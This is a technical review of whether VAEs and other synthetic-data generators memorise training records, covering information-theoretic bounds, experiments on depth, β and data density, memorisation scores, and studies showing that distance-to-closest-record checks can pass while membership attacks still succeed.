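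Other decoders generate a record field by field, and the probabilities for each field depend on the code and on all the fields generated so far. This design is common for text and other sequences. Suppose such a decoder has stored the 4,096 coin-toss records and receives a code that carries no information. It draws the first field at random, which leaves about half of the stored records as possible continuations. The second field leaves about a quarter. After a dozen fields or so, typically only one or a few records still fit. Soon the random draws have singled out one person's record, as the 12-bit code would have done, and the decoder completes it without error.

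This model has a rate of zero and a loss of only 12 bits per record, because it gives each training record a probability of 1 in 4,096. The grid encoder with narrow spreads has a higher loss, 23.5 bits. Researchers call it posterior collapse when a VAE's encoder outputs the prior for every record, so that the decoder works without the code. They usually treat this as a failure because the codes are useless for analysing the data, but someone who judged privacy by the rate would give this model the best possible score.

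Bozkurt and colleagues give the general result. If both networks have unlimited capacity, the lowest achievable loss for a given amount of mutual information is

loss = entropy of the training data + (β − 1) × mutual information

With β above 1, the loss is lowest when the mutual information is zero, which means the code is empty. The minimum loss equals the entropy of the training data, which is ln N for N different records. A model can reach it only by generating the training records themselves, each with a probability of 1/N. As they put it, a generator of unlimited capacity "will fully memorize the training data". Raising β further doesn't reduce the decoder's memorisation, because the code is already empty.

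Real networks have limited capacity, and the result does not predict how much a given VAE will memorise. It does show that, without assumptions about the decoder, a low rate does not prove that the model has stored no records.

### Information in the weights

Premise 2 depends on how much the trained weights, W, reveal about the training table, S. The mutual information I(S; W) measures this. W is partly random because the starting weights, the order of the batches and the noise in the codes are random.

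In the coin-toss example, a decoder that can reproduce all 4,096 records reveals everything about the table except the order of its rows. That is about 776,000 of the table's 819,200 bits, while the rate is 23.5 bits, or zero if the decoder works field by field. The rate cannot limit I(S; W), because the record also reaches the weights through the comparison between the decoder's output and the original record.

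Learning theorists have studied I(S; W) mainly in order to bound the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, review this work and sharpen several of its inequalities. One of the known bounds they start from uses a stricter relative of mutual information called maximal leakage. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the weights can improve anyone's chance of correctly guessing some fact about the training table. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a table of n records, the bound becomes

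P( gap ≥ η ) ≤ 2 × exp( leakage − 2nη² )

The value of 2nη² is about 82 nats for 4,096 records and a gap of η = 0.1. The bound therefore excludes nothing once the leakage exceeds about 81 nats (117 bits), which is less than the 200 bits leaked by storing a single coin-toss record in full.

The bound implies that a model whose weights leak very little must generalise well, but a model that generalises well can still leak a great deal about a few people. If it stores only one record out of 4,096, its average loss hardly changes. A small gap between training and test loss is therefore weak evidence of privacy. Liu and colleagues distinguish privacy from memorisation. In their description, privacy concerns whether an algorithm's output reveals sensitive training data, usually about individuals, and memorisation concerns whether the model has retained specific examples that it can later reveal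 or exploit.

### Bounds for VAEs

Two recent papers apply these ideas to models with an encoder and a decoder, and their conclusions about whether the decoder matters seem at first to conflict.

Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, compare the error a VAE makes when it rebuilds its training records with the average difference between its synthetic records and fresh real ones. Their bound on this gap is, up to a constant that depends on the loss, the average over the training records of

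√( rate for this record + I( output ; record | code ) )

The rate for this record is the KL divergence between its bell curve and the prior. The other quantity is the information that the rebuilt record contains about the original beyond what was in the code. It can be above zero even though the decoder sees only the code, because the decoder's weights were trained on a table that included the record, and the calculation averages over all the tables that might have been used for training. Anything in the output that did not come from the code must have come from the weights.

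The coin-toss example shows how large this term can be. The output reproduces a record of 200 random bits, and the code can have supplied at most 23.5 of them, so at least 176 bits per record must have come from the decoder's weights. If the code were smaller and the output still correct, the weights would have to supply even more.

Chen and colleagues point out that if the codes contain no information about the training data, as in posterior collapse, the gap is due entirely to the decoder. They also observe that ordinary VAE training penalises the rate but not the decoder's term, which they say is "often overlooked". As a possible remedy, they derive an extra penalty based on how much the trained decoder's outputs differ from those of a copy with random weights.

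Earlier work by Mbacke and colleagues, published in 2024, gave PAC-Bayes bounds for VAEs. Bounds of this kind limit overfitting according to how far training has moved a model from a distribution fixed in advance. The VAE bounds depend on the encoder's KL divergence from the prior, but they hold only if the decoder is fixed beforehand. Such a decoder cannot have memorised any training records, so the bounds do not directly support the argument that the bottleneck prevents memorisation.

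Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, call this assumption impractical and remove it. Their paper contains the best theoretical evidence in favour of the bottleneck. It covers vector-quantised VAEs (VQ-VAEs), whose encoder picks an entry from a learned list of codes (the codebook) instead of drawing a code from a bell curve. They prove bounds on the gap in reconstruction error between new and training records. These bounds do not depend on the decoder's complexity, even when all parts of the model are trained together. When they enlarged the decoder of a model for handwritten digits by about 74,000 parameters, the measured gap hardly changed.

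An extreme case makes the result plausible. If the codebook has only one entry, every record gets the same code and the decoder can produce only one output. Even a very large decoder can then do no better than something like the average record, which will be about as wrong for new records as for training records. With a few more entries, the decoder can produce a few more outputs, each shared by many records. The same mechanism operates in the coin-toss table at a spread of 0.5.

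The theorem is limited as a privacy guarantee. It concerns an average and includes an allowance of Δ/√n, where Δ is the largest possible error and n is the number of records. One perfectly memorised record changes the average by at most Δ/n, so with 4,096 records, 64 could be perfectly memorised without exceeding the allowance. The theorem also assumes that the decoder rebuilds each record from its code alone, so it does not cover decoders that generate one field at a time based partly on the fields already generated. Futami and Fujisawa add that their sharper bound is hard to compute and that their analysis is justified only for discrete codes, whereas most of the VAEs proposed for health data use continuous ones.

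Futami and Fujisawa's bound also depends on information in the weights, but in a different part of the model. It grows with I(encoder and codebook; S), the information that the encoder and codebook hold about the training table. If the trained encoder gives particular people their own codes, this term or the term for the complexity of the codes must be large. The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. They measure the quality of new synthetic records, while Futami and Fujisawa measure the reconstruction of existing ones, but both need a limit on how much information some of the trained weights hold about the data.

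None of these averages measures how much the weights reveal about a particular patient. A suitable measure is the information that the weights add about one record for someone who already knows all the others. An attacker with 4,095 of the coin-toss records and a decoder that has memorised the table would learn all 200 bits of the missing one. If the training procedure satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, this quantity is at most ε nats, whatever the architecture. At ε = 1, the attacker would learn at most 1.44 bits on average.

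## Experiments that tighten and loosen the bottleneck

A decoder of unlimited capacity would memorise its training records, but real decoders are limited, and training may never find the solution that stores every record. Bozkurt and colleagues trained more than 6,000 VAEs with different values of β, network depths and training sets, then had each model reconstruct images it had never seen. A decoder that can only output stored images will return a similar training image, while one that has learned how the images vary will return something close to the new image.

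### One shape, 163,840 pictures

Most of these experiments use computer-drawn pictures of a J-shaped Tetris block that vary in colour, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The researchers chose a J because it looks different at every angle. They had considered an existing collection of simple shapes, but those shapes are so compact that rotating one changes few pixels, which would make a memorised neighbour hard to distinguish from a correct answer.

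The dense training set is a random half of the pictures, about 82,000. The sparse set has 16,384 pictures, spread over the same range of colours, sizes, angles and positions. If the pictures lay on a regular grid, the dense set would have nearly ten settings of each factor and the sparse set about seven.

Every model had a code of ten numbers and a standard Gaussian prior. The encoder and decoder had either one hidden layer each or three each. The researchers tried 12 values of β between 0.001 and 5, and trained each combination five times from different random starting weights.

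### Where memorisation appeared

The one-layer and three-layer networks showed no memorisation when trained on the dense set, and the three-layer networks rebuilt unseen pictures consistently better.

With the sparse set, lowering β first improved the one-layer networks' reconstructions of unseen pictures and then made them slightly worse, which is the textbook pattern. The decline was mild overfitting, since it disappeared when the researchers stopped training earlier, and the outputs did not look like stored pictures. The three-layer networks did memorise, and when given an unseen picture they sometimes returned something that resembled one of its neighbours in the training set.

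The sparse set is smaller and more thinly spread than the dense one, so Bozkurt and colleagues tested the two differences separately. They built small training sets from a narrower range of pictures, which kept the spacing as tight as in the dense set. The three-layer networks then performed almost identically with 8,000 pictures and with 56,000. They also built a training set of about 82,000 pictures with gaps arranged like the squares of a checkerboard in all five factors, and the results resembled those for the sparse set. On the hardest quarter of the test pictures, the three-layer network's output was closer to the blend of training pictures that the optimal-decoder formula predicts than to the picture it was meant to rebuild. The distance from a new picture to its nearest training picture therefore mattered more than the number of training pictures.

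In the three-layer networks trained on sparse data, β had the opposite effect to the one the privacy argument predicts. Memorised reconstructions appeared at larger values of β, including the usual setting of 1, and the researchers saw none at small values. These networks gave unseen pictures the highest probability at β = 0.1, where they almost matched the one-layer networks. Raising β also widened the gap between their reconstruction errors on training and test pictures, whereas it narrowed the gap in one-layer networks. Raising β above 1 to prevent memorisation, as the developers of the hospital access-log system recommend, would have been counterproductive in the three-layer networks.

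Memorisation also did not track the amount of information in the code. At β = 0.1 the mutual information was at its maximum, 14 bits for 16,384 records, yet the model reconstructed new pictures well. The optimal decoder would have returned a stored picture for almost any such code. A real network has to fit a fairly smooth function to its training examples, and it can produce something new between two of them.

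### Why a looser bottleneck helped

To find out which part of the rate caused the harm, Bozkurt and colleagues trained more models, penalising only the mutual information in some and only the mismatch between the codes and the prior in others. Penalising only the mismatch gave almost the same results as the ordinary rate penalty, while penalising only the mutual information gave very different ones. The harm therefore seems to come from forcing the codes to match the prior.

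The researchers suggest that this happens because the prior is a single smooth cloud, while real data often form separate groups. If the codes must fill the cloud without gaps, the codes of very different records end up next to each other, and the decoder has to switch abruptly from one kind of output to another. On this explanation, a smaller β lets the groups move apart and the decoder change more gradually. Consistent with this, the decoder's weights grew as β rose, which they take as a sign that it had learned a more complicated function.

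This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The J-shaped pictures all show the same shape, so boundaries between classes of object cannot account for the main result. The pattern also did not always hold. Deep networks trained on small sets of digits, clothing and toy photographs mostly did better on unseen images as β fell, though they sometimes got slightly worse at the lowest values. But on computer-drawn scenes of coloured solids, the deep networks did best at an intermediate β, even more clearly than the shallow ones. With the dense set of J-shaped pictures, the models gave unseen pictures the highest probability when β was near 1.

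These results do not establish β = 0.1 as a privacy setting. Bozkurt and colleagues focused on rebuilding images and treated generation as secondary, so they did not count how many pictures generated from the prior were copies. They also did not attack the models. A decoder that handles new pictures well might still return a training picture if given the right code. Their networks were also small, and each output was a probability between 0 and 1. When they tried Gaussian outputs, which tabular VAEs often use for numerical columns, the three-layer networks lost much of their variety, so the result for deep networks may not carry over to such tables.

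### Withholding the nines

In another experiment, Bozkurt and colleagues trained VAEs with a larger code of 50 numbers on handwritten digits from 0 to 8, then tested them on reconstructing nines. The network with one hidden layer produced passable nines, but the network with three layers usually returned something very close to a single training image.

They repeated this with 17 architectures. The number of layers mattered more than the number of weights, and networks with one hidden layer rebuilt the nine however many weights they had. The number of weights in a decoder therefore shows how much it could store, but is a poor guide to how much it will. The VAE that memorised its 100 training digits is the extreme case of sparse data.

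### Autoencoders without noise

Older experiments with ordinary autoencoders, which have no rate penalty either, show the effect of depth more clearly. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained autoencoders until they rebuilt their training images almost perfectly. They then passed new images through the networks and fed the outputs back in many times. In a seven-layer network trained on 100 digits, the new images turned almost exclusively into training images. In a 14-layer network trained on 20 digits, this happened after a single pass.

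An image is called an attractor if nearby images move towards it under this repetition. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, counted how many of 100 training digits became attractors in networks of different sizes:

| Hidden layers | 128 units per layer | 256 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
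| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 26 | 83 | 86 | 94 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

In the same work, a ten-layer network with 1,024 units per layer stored 500 small photographs. The researchers started the repetition from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 images of pure noise, and every run they checked ended at one of the 500 stored photographs.

Good performance on new data does not rule out such storage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2018) proved that, for any training set, some autoencoder reconstructs new records with arbitrarily small average error and still has every training record as an attractor. They also found memorisation throughout training, so stopping early did not prevent it. The VAEs at β = 0.1 could therefore have stored training pictures even though they reconstruct new ones well.

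The numbers in the table do not apply directly to VAEs, because the networks' hidden layers pass on exact values, while a VAE adds noise to its code. That noise would normally prevent reconstruction errors as low as the networks reached, which were below 10⁻⁸. Extracting records by feeding outputs back in also requires the encoder, so only someone with the whole model could do it.

### A test for copies in generated data

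In *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) developed a test that checks the generated records themselves for copying. The test measures the distance to the nearest training record for every generated record and for every record in a set of real records held out from training. It then compares each generated record with each held-out one and counts how often the generated record is farther from the training data.

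With a good model, generated records should be farther from the training data in about half of the pairs. If they are farther away in only 30%, they are systematically closer to the training data than new real records from the same population would be. The standard score calculated from this count is negative when the model copies and positive when it imitates the data badly.

A single score for all the data can hide copying, because a model may copy in one region and do poorly in another. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into clusters, score each cluster and average the results. One of their VAEs, trained on handwritten digits, scored −8.5 in one cluster and +3.3 in another.

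They then compared three-layer VAEs of different sizes. The larger ones scored below zero and the smaller ones above, and the models with scores near zero had the best ELBO on held-out digits. The gap between the training and held-out ELBO, which developers often use to detect overfitting, hardly changed. An organisation that monitors only that gap could release a model that copies its training data.

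The smaller models had both fewer units per layer and shorter codes, so the experiment cannot show which of the two reduced the copying. Bozkurt and colleagues found that width made little difference to how well their VAEs handled new images, but they did not test generated images for copying.

The clusters are a weak point of the test. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that copying can occur in irregular regions that the usual clustering method cannot find, and proposes a method that is guaranteed to detect copying given enough data. The original test needs at least 20 held-out records in each cluster. A hospital that held out 100 of its 521 anaesthesia patients could therefore use at most five clusters, and a single copied patient would change a cluster's average too little to be noticed.

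### Smaller codes and simpler encoders

Shortening the code is one possible way to tighten the bottleneck. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, tested this on 30 autoencoders without noise, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They repeatedly decoded and re-encoded each code until it stopped changing, at a point called an attractor, then compared the resulting images with the training data. The networks with the shortest codes, 2 to 16 numbers, produced the images most similar to training images and had the largest errors on new ones.

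Fumero and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting. A network with a code this short cannot represent the variety of its data, and they argue that the strong restriction itself turns training examples into attractors. Their measure of similarity is lenient. A typical-looking seven will resemble some training seven even if the network has not stored it, so the result is weak evidence about individual records. It is still evidence against the assumption that a shorter code always means less memorisation.

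The length of a VAE's code may hardly matter, because the rate penalty switches off dimensions that improve reconstruction too little to offset it. *Glioma IDH Classification via CVAE* (2026) describes a conditional VAE for light spectra from brain tumour samples. At β = 0.5, only about three to five dimensions contributed more than 0.01 to the KL divergence, whether the code had 16, 32 or 64. With β lowered to 0.25, just 5 of 32 were active. The work did not measure memorisation, but it shows that code length can be a poor description of the bottleneck. The active dimensions may also not be equally risky. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025), which deals with the larger VAEs inside image generators, proposes that memorisation is most likely in the dimensions to which the decoder is most sensitive.

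The encoder can also be restricted without changing the code. Shu and colleagues did this either by adding noise to the encoder's input, so that it had to give similar records similar codes, or by capping the size of its weights. With the same decoder architecture throughout, the restricted encoders typically raised the average log-probability of test images by 0.5 to 1 nat on three sets of images. Too much restriction made the models underfit, and a larger encoder lowered the result for digits by half a nat. What the decoder learned therefore depended on the encoder it was trained with. But these are averages over test images, so the improvement is not evidence that any particular training record became safer.

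### How firmly each factor is shown

The evidence is strongest for data density. Bozkurt and colleagues varied it separately from the number of records and found the same effect with two different training sets. More recently, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports a consistent result in other generative models, with a sharp transition as the training set grows. The regions around training sequences that lead back to them shrink, and similar regions form around unseen sequences, until the model recovers both equally well from corrupted versions. This transition depends on the size of the training set, which is compatible with the density finding because drawing more records from the same population also packs them more closely.

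The evidence that depth increases memorisation is also strong, since the effect appeared in both VAEs and autoencoders without noise. It is less certain that the decoder's depth is responsible. Bozkurt and colleagues added layers to the encoder and decoder at the same time. Futami and Fujisawa enlarged only the decoder of their VQ-VAE, found that the gap between test and training error barely changed, and concluded that careful encoder design matters more for generalisation. An experiment that varied encoder and decoder depth independently, and tested the generated records for copies, would show whether the decoder's depth is responsible.

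The evidence on β comes mainly from one large study with repeated runs and several datasets. It is enough to refute the general claim that a higher β prevents memorisation, but it does not establish that a lower β is safer. Neither Fumero and colleagues' autoencoders nor the tumour VAE provides a comparable test on larger models or on patient tables.

None of these studies measured how copying changes when only the length of a VAE's code changes. Claims that a code of 10 or 100 numbers is short enough to protect patients therefore have little experimental support.

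Clinical tables probably belong with the sparse training sets. Even if just five independent factors explained all the differences among the 521 anaesthesia patients, a regular grid of those patients would cover only three or four settings of each factor. The set of J-shaped pictures where the deep networks memorised covered about seven settings per factor.

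## Whether the absence of near-copies shows that nothing was memorised

A model can depend heavily on one person's record even when no synthetic row resembles that person, and an outsider may be able to detect this dependence. Developers who rely on Premise 4, that data without copies of real records is private, search for copies, find none, and conclude that the model memorised nothing. Their search shows only that the table contains no copies. The anaesthesia study does not show even that, because its figure of more than 99.9% dissimilar patients allows up to nine close matches in its cohort of 10,000.

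### Looking at nearest neighbours

The simplest way to search for copies is by eye. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* (2022), by Bing, Dittadi and colleagues, describes a model that generates intensive care records, built using data on 34,472 patients. The researchers picked one synthetic patient at random, plotted it beside the three most similar real patients, and saw shared patterns but no copy. They took this as a sign that the model "does not memorize the sensitive training data", although they called the comparison qualitative and offered no strong guarantee of privacy.

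One patient is a very small sample. If 1% of the synthetic patients were copies, a single random pick would miss them 99 times out of 100, and it would take about 300 picks to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, add that the usual measure of distance between images easily misses near-copies, since shifting a training picture by a few pixels can put it far from the original by that measure. While studying a standard collection of small photographs, they also noticed that certain pictures of cars occurred in it several times, and then happened to see the same cars among the sample outputs in other researchers' papers.

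### Distance to closest record

Distance to closest record is the distance from a synthetic row to the nearest training row. The program puts the numerical columns on a common scale, then calculates this distance for every synthetic row. A typical version adds the straight-line distance over the numerical columns to the number of categorical columns that differ.

In a table where ages span 80 years and blood pressures span 100 units, a synthetic patient might be aged 60 with a blood pressure of 140 and diabetes. A real diabetic patient aged 64 with a pressure of 135 differs by 0.05 of the range in each numerical column, which gives a Euclidean distance of 0.07. A real patient aged 60 with a pressure of 140 but no diabetes is 1 away, because a mismatched category counts as much as the full range of a number. The choice of distance measure determines which real patient counts as the closest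 record.

A distance of 0.07 means little by itself, since in a table with many similar patients, any new patient may be that close to an existing one. The usual benchmark is a holdout set of real records, as in Meehan and colleagues' data-copying test. The program measures the distance from each holdout record to its closest training record and takes the 5th percentile of these distances. The synthetic table passes if the 5th percentile of its own distances to the training records is at least as large.

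Another version measures the share of synthetic records that lie closer to a training record than to any holdout record. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) interprets a share near 50% as a strong case for "plausible deniability for any individual".

Two other checks often accompany these. The identical match share is the proportion of synthetic rows that exactly copy a training record. The nearest neighbour distance ratio is the distance from a synthetic row to its closest training record, divided by the distance to the second closest. A low ratio means that the row lies much closer to one person's record than to any other.

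There is an attractive argument that a model which produces no near-copies has memorised nothing. If synthetic patients are no closer to the training patients than other real patients are, the model seems to have learned about the population and nothing about its individual members. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) illustrates this persuasively by placing a histogram whose smallest distances are far from zero beside one with many exact copies at zero. *TabKDE* (2026) similarly treats overlapping distances to training and holdout records as a sign that the synthetic data reflects general patterns.

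But these tests summarise a whole table. Under the 5th percentile rule, a table of 10,000 rows could contain 400 lightly altered copies of real patients' records and still pass, as long as fewer than 100 of the other rows fell below the holdout benchmark.

Some versions use a weaker benchmark than a holdout set. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares how close synthetic records and random values are to the real data. A score of 0.3 means that the synthetic records are 70% closer than the random ones. The paper accepts any generator that scores above 0.1 as "sufficiently private", but concedes that the threshold may seem arbitrary.

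Companies rely on such checks too. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined the public claims of 12 synthetic data providers. All 12 used a check or filter based on similarity, and five did not offer differentially private training.

### A score for dependence on one record

Van den Burg and Williams measure a model's dependence on a record directly. For a training table D and a record x in it, the memorisation score is

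M(x) = ln P(x | D) − ln P(x | D without x)

Here P(x | D) is the probability the model assigns to record x after training on D, averaged over many training runs because each run involves random choices. A score of 0 means that including the record in the training data made no difference to its probability. A score of 10 means that including it made the record e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely. A patient's record that becomes fifty times more likely scores 3.9.

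Calculating this exactly for 60,000 handwritten digits would mean leaving out each digit in turn and training at least 60,000 models. Van den Burg and Williams instead divide the data at random into ten parts and train ten models, each with a different part left out. They do this for ten different divisions, which gives 100 models. Each record is in the training data of 90 models and left out of the other 10. They average the record's probability over each group and take the difference between the logarithms of the two averages.

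This shortcut probably makes the scores somewhat too high. An average of probabilities depends mostly on the run with the highest probability, and a group of 90 models is more likely than a group of 10 to include an unusually high value. The effect matters most where runs differ by many nats, so it could account for part of a typical record's score.

The idea comes from Vitaly Feldman's 2019 work on models that assign labels. He argued that many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example, each appearing only once or twice. A model has too few examples of such a kind to learn a general rule, so it must memorise their labels to label similar cases correctly. On this account, even a carefully trained model can memorise some of its training data.

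A generative model has a similar problem. It has to assign some probability to regions with few records, and a single record may account for all the probability in such a region. Van den Burg and Williams compare two simple models. A single bell curve fitted to a whole dataset barely changes when one record is removed, unless that record is an outlier. If a model instead places a small bump of probability on every record, removing the only record in a sparse region removes nearly all the probability there. Feldman's argument therefore suggests that unusual patients would have the highest scores.

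If training satisfies differential privacy (DP) with δ = 0, no record's score can exceed ε, although a low score does not prove that training satisfies this definition. DP training normally has a small positive δ, and the limit then does not apply to events as improbable as generating one particular image.

### What the score found in VAEs

Van den Burg and Williams trained VAEs with the ordinary objective (β = 1) on three collections of images, resized to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained on the digit images twice, the second time with a learning rate ten times smaller, so each batch changed the weights less.

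| Training images | Median score | Highest score | Highest score per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4.4 | about 210 | 0.2 |
| Handwritten digits, smaller learning rate | 3.5 | about 80 | 0.08 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 97 | about 900 | 0.3 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | about 60 | about 6,500 | 2.1 |

The last column gives the highest score divided by the number of values in an image, which is 1,024 for the digits and 3,072 for the colour photographs. Scores from different collections are not directly comparable, so the table does not show that the photographs are more exposed than the digits.

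Some of the most memorised photographs in CIFAR-10 looked odd, but others looked much like photographs with low scores. Van den Burg and Williams called the 5% of faces with the highest scores highly memorised. More than half of these had probabilities within the middle 90% for the whole collection, so a search for outliers would miss these exposed records. Faces with low probabilities were more often highly memorised, but many other highly memorised faces had typical probabilities only because the model had trained on them.

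With the smaller learning rate, the model's average loss was about the same on training and test images, yet one digit's log-probability rose from about −178 when it was absent from the training data to about −97 when it was present. The higher value was about average for images of the same numeral, so the digit was a far outlier only when the model had not been trained on it.

Stopping training earlier would not have removed the effect. With the larger learning rate, the scores of the most memorised digits were already high before a gap between training and test loss appeared. They kept rising, then began to level off.

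Van den Burg and Williams also compared the memorisation score with a nearest-neighbour test. For each training image, they divided the distance to the closest holdout image by the distance to the closest generated image. A ratio above 1 means that the closest generated image was nearer to the training image than any holdout image was, which suggests copying. The ratio had no strong correlation with the memorisation score for faces, and no clear relation for digits at either learning rate.

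### Why a high score need not mean a visible copy

The gap of 81 nats for the outlying digit is spread over 1,024 pixels, or about 0.08 nats per pixel. On average, training on the digit made the correct value of each pixel only about 8% more likely, and nobody would notice a change that small in a generated image.

But the gap would also be about 81 nats if 37 pixels in an unusual pen stroke went from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 and the rest stayed the same. The model might then draw that stroke only because this digit was in the training data. The score cannot distinguish this case from one where the change is spread across the whole image. The highest score among the faces is harder to dismiss, because it corresponds to an average eightfold increase in the probability density of each colour value.

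The weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that the nearest-neighbour test overlooked copies. There may have been none, and a ratio based on one set of generated images is noisy for any single record. The experiments still count against premise 4, because the model's dependence on a record did not show up as closeness in its output. Someone with the decoder can estimate a record's probability and may notice that it is suspiciously high. Tests on tables are needed to find out whether someone with only a synthetic table can detect anything.

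### Tables that pass and still leak

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on three older generators: one that copies each column's frequencies separately, one that models the relationships between columns as a network of probabilities (Baynet), and a GAN for tables (CTGAN). They trained each on two census datasets and one bank marketing dataset, which gave nine combinations.

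The experiment used 100 unusual records as targets for each combination. The attacker has the target's full record and a separate sample from the same population, and knows how the generator works. The attacker trains 1,000 generators, half of them on data that includes the target, and counts how many rows in each synthetic table match the target on random subsets of columns. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict from these counts whether the target was in the training data.

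Yao and colleagues tested the classifier on tables from another 1,000 generators for each target. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a table made with the target higher than one made without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed the distance test, the identical match test and the neighbour ratio test. Baynet on the UK census did worst, with 12% of tables failing at least one test. The attack still reached an AUC of 0.6 or more for a sizeable share of the targets in most combinations, and 0.8 or more for some. Discarding the census tables that had failed a test did not meaningfully change the attack's success.

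The choice of unusual targets is open to objection. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked 13 privacy experts to rate proposed rules for measuring privacy. The panel agreed that measurements should cover all records instead of a preselected "vulnerable" group, partly because nobody can reliably tell in advance which records are most exposed. Yao and colleagues did attack every record in one case, where Baynet was trained on 1,000 people from the US census data. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every table had passed all three checks.

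Yao and colleagues also tested two diffusion models, which generate records by gradually removing noise. All 20 tables passed the distance test, but on many of these tables, attacks with access to the models' internals identified more than 20% of members without wrongly flagging any of 200 non-members. A table's average distance showed no clear correlation with the attacks' success, though this part of the evidence is weak because there were only ten tables per model.

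One record shows why distance measures can miss a leak. The attack's best result against the older generators was an AUC of 0.94, for the only person in the US census data whose country of birth was recorded as "Holland-Netherlands". Of the GANs trained with this person's record, 92% produced synthetic people with that value, while none of those trained without it did.

This is the lighthouse keeper's problem in real data. The synthetic people born in the Netherlands could differ from the real one in every other column, and they were not the closest rows to the real record. One revealing value barely changes a distance that counts all columns equally. An outsider would still need a reason to think that no other Dutch-born person could have been in the sample, and is more likely to have one for a small clinic than for a national census.

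The results of Yao and colleagues and of Ganev and De Cristofaro show that, for any generator, passing a distance check is poor evidence that nothing was memorised. Neither group tested a VAE, so the results do not show how often tables generated by VAEs leak. The addiction clinic's VAE illustrated that the leak through a unique category is not specific to GANs.

### Leaks through the checks themselves

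Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed tables that pass all three checks despite obvious privacy violations. One "synthetic" table is an exact copy of the holdout set. It passes because its distances to the training data are by definition identical to the benchmark, but it publishes half of the sensitive records.

Another table contains an imperceptibly altered copy of every outlier in the training data, and five times as many copies of a single common point as there are training records. It has no exact matches, and the repeated point keeps the 5th percentile high. A trained generator is unlikely to produce either table, but they show that the checks provide no protection in the worst case.

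Removing copies before release, as Nikolentzos and colleagues advised for their hospital timelines, can itself leak information about the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 100,000 datasets of two-dimensional points and deleted every point too close to a training record. Together, the remaining points left visible holes around the outliers, which revealed where the real records were. This attack extends to tables with many columns only if the attacker has a particular person in mind. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment* similarly warns that if a large enough synthetic dataset contains no exact match for a record, that absence could reveal that the record was in the training data.

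Their strongest attacks assume the provider also lets customers run the checks on tables they have edited. An attacker can then submit a synthetic table with and without a target's record. If the share of identical matches changes, the target was in the training data. This attack took two queries and less than a second, and achieved an AUC of 1 on every generator they tried. With more queries, the attacker could work out individual distances and adjust guesses column by column until they matched real records. This method recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers across five generators and several datasets.

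These figures are not evidence of memorisation, because the attack got its information from the checks. It also recovered about 79% of a small training table when the "generator" only picked random values for each column. DP training did not help, because the checks still used the real data without added noise. An attacker with one synthetic table and one set of results did far worse, recovering 8% to 17% of the outliers in the smallest census extract, with many false guesses, and none in the larger datasets. An organisation that publishes a single table and keeps its detailed scores private avoids most of this risk.

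Ganev and De Cristofaro told the two main companies that use such checks about their findings. One stopped offering privacy filters alongside DP training, and the other added DP training to its product. Ganev worked for a synthetic data provider at the time and also co-wrote *The DCR Delusion*, so the two investigations are not fully independent. A white paper from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation, also reports that distance to closest record does not reliably measure privacy risk.

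### What distance checks can catch

Defenders of these checks can reply that they work for their intended purpose. MOSTLY AI says distance to closest record is meant to catch bad synthetic data made by adding noise to the original records.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) tested this by deliberately leaking growing shares of the training records into a table of other real records. They scaled the distance measure so that 0 meant no detected risk and 1 meant that every record was at risk. As the leaked share grew, the measure rose from about 0 to 1 on all three of their datasets. Several of the researchers work for the synthetic data company Aindo.

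They then deliberately overfitted a generator based on a language model until its loss on new data had doubled from its lowest value. The distance measure rose from about 0 to between 0.48 and 0.57. On hospital data from Texas, it reached 0.48 even though fewer than 2% of the synthetic rows were exact copies. Distance checks can therefore reveal near-copying that a count of exact duplicates would miss.

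Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also argue that attacks requiring access to the generator or its training method are rarely possible in practice. This is a fair point about outside attackers, but the organisation that holds the data has that access and can run the attacks itself before release.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Yao and colleagues accept that distance checks detect the most severe violations, such as a table made mostly of copies. The smallest leak that Plasencia Palacios and colleagues planted was a fifth of the training table, or 5,000 people in their census data, so their experiment does not show whether the measure would detect a leak about one person. Plasencia Palacios warns, in a doctoral thesis that Aindo helped to fund (*Synthetic Tabular Data at the Intersection of AI and Privacy*), that a generator may look safe on one measure but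 be vulnerable on another, which creates "a false sense of security".

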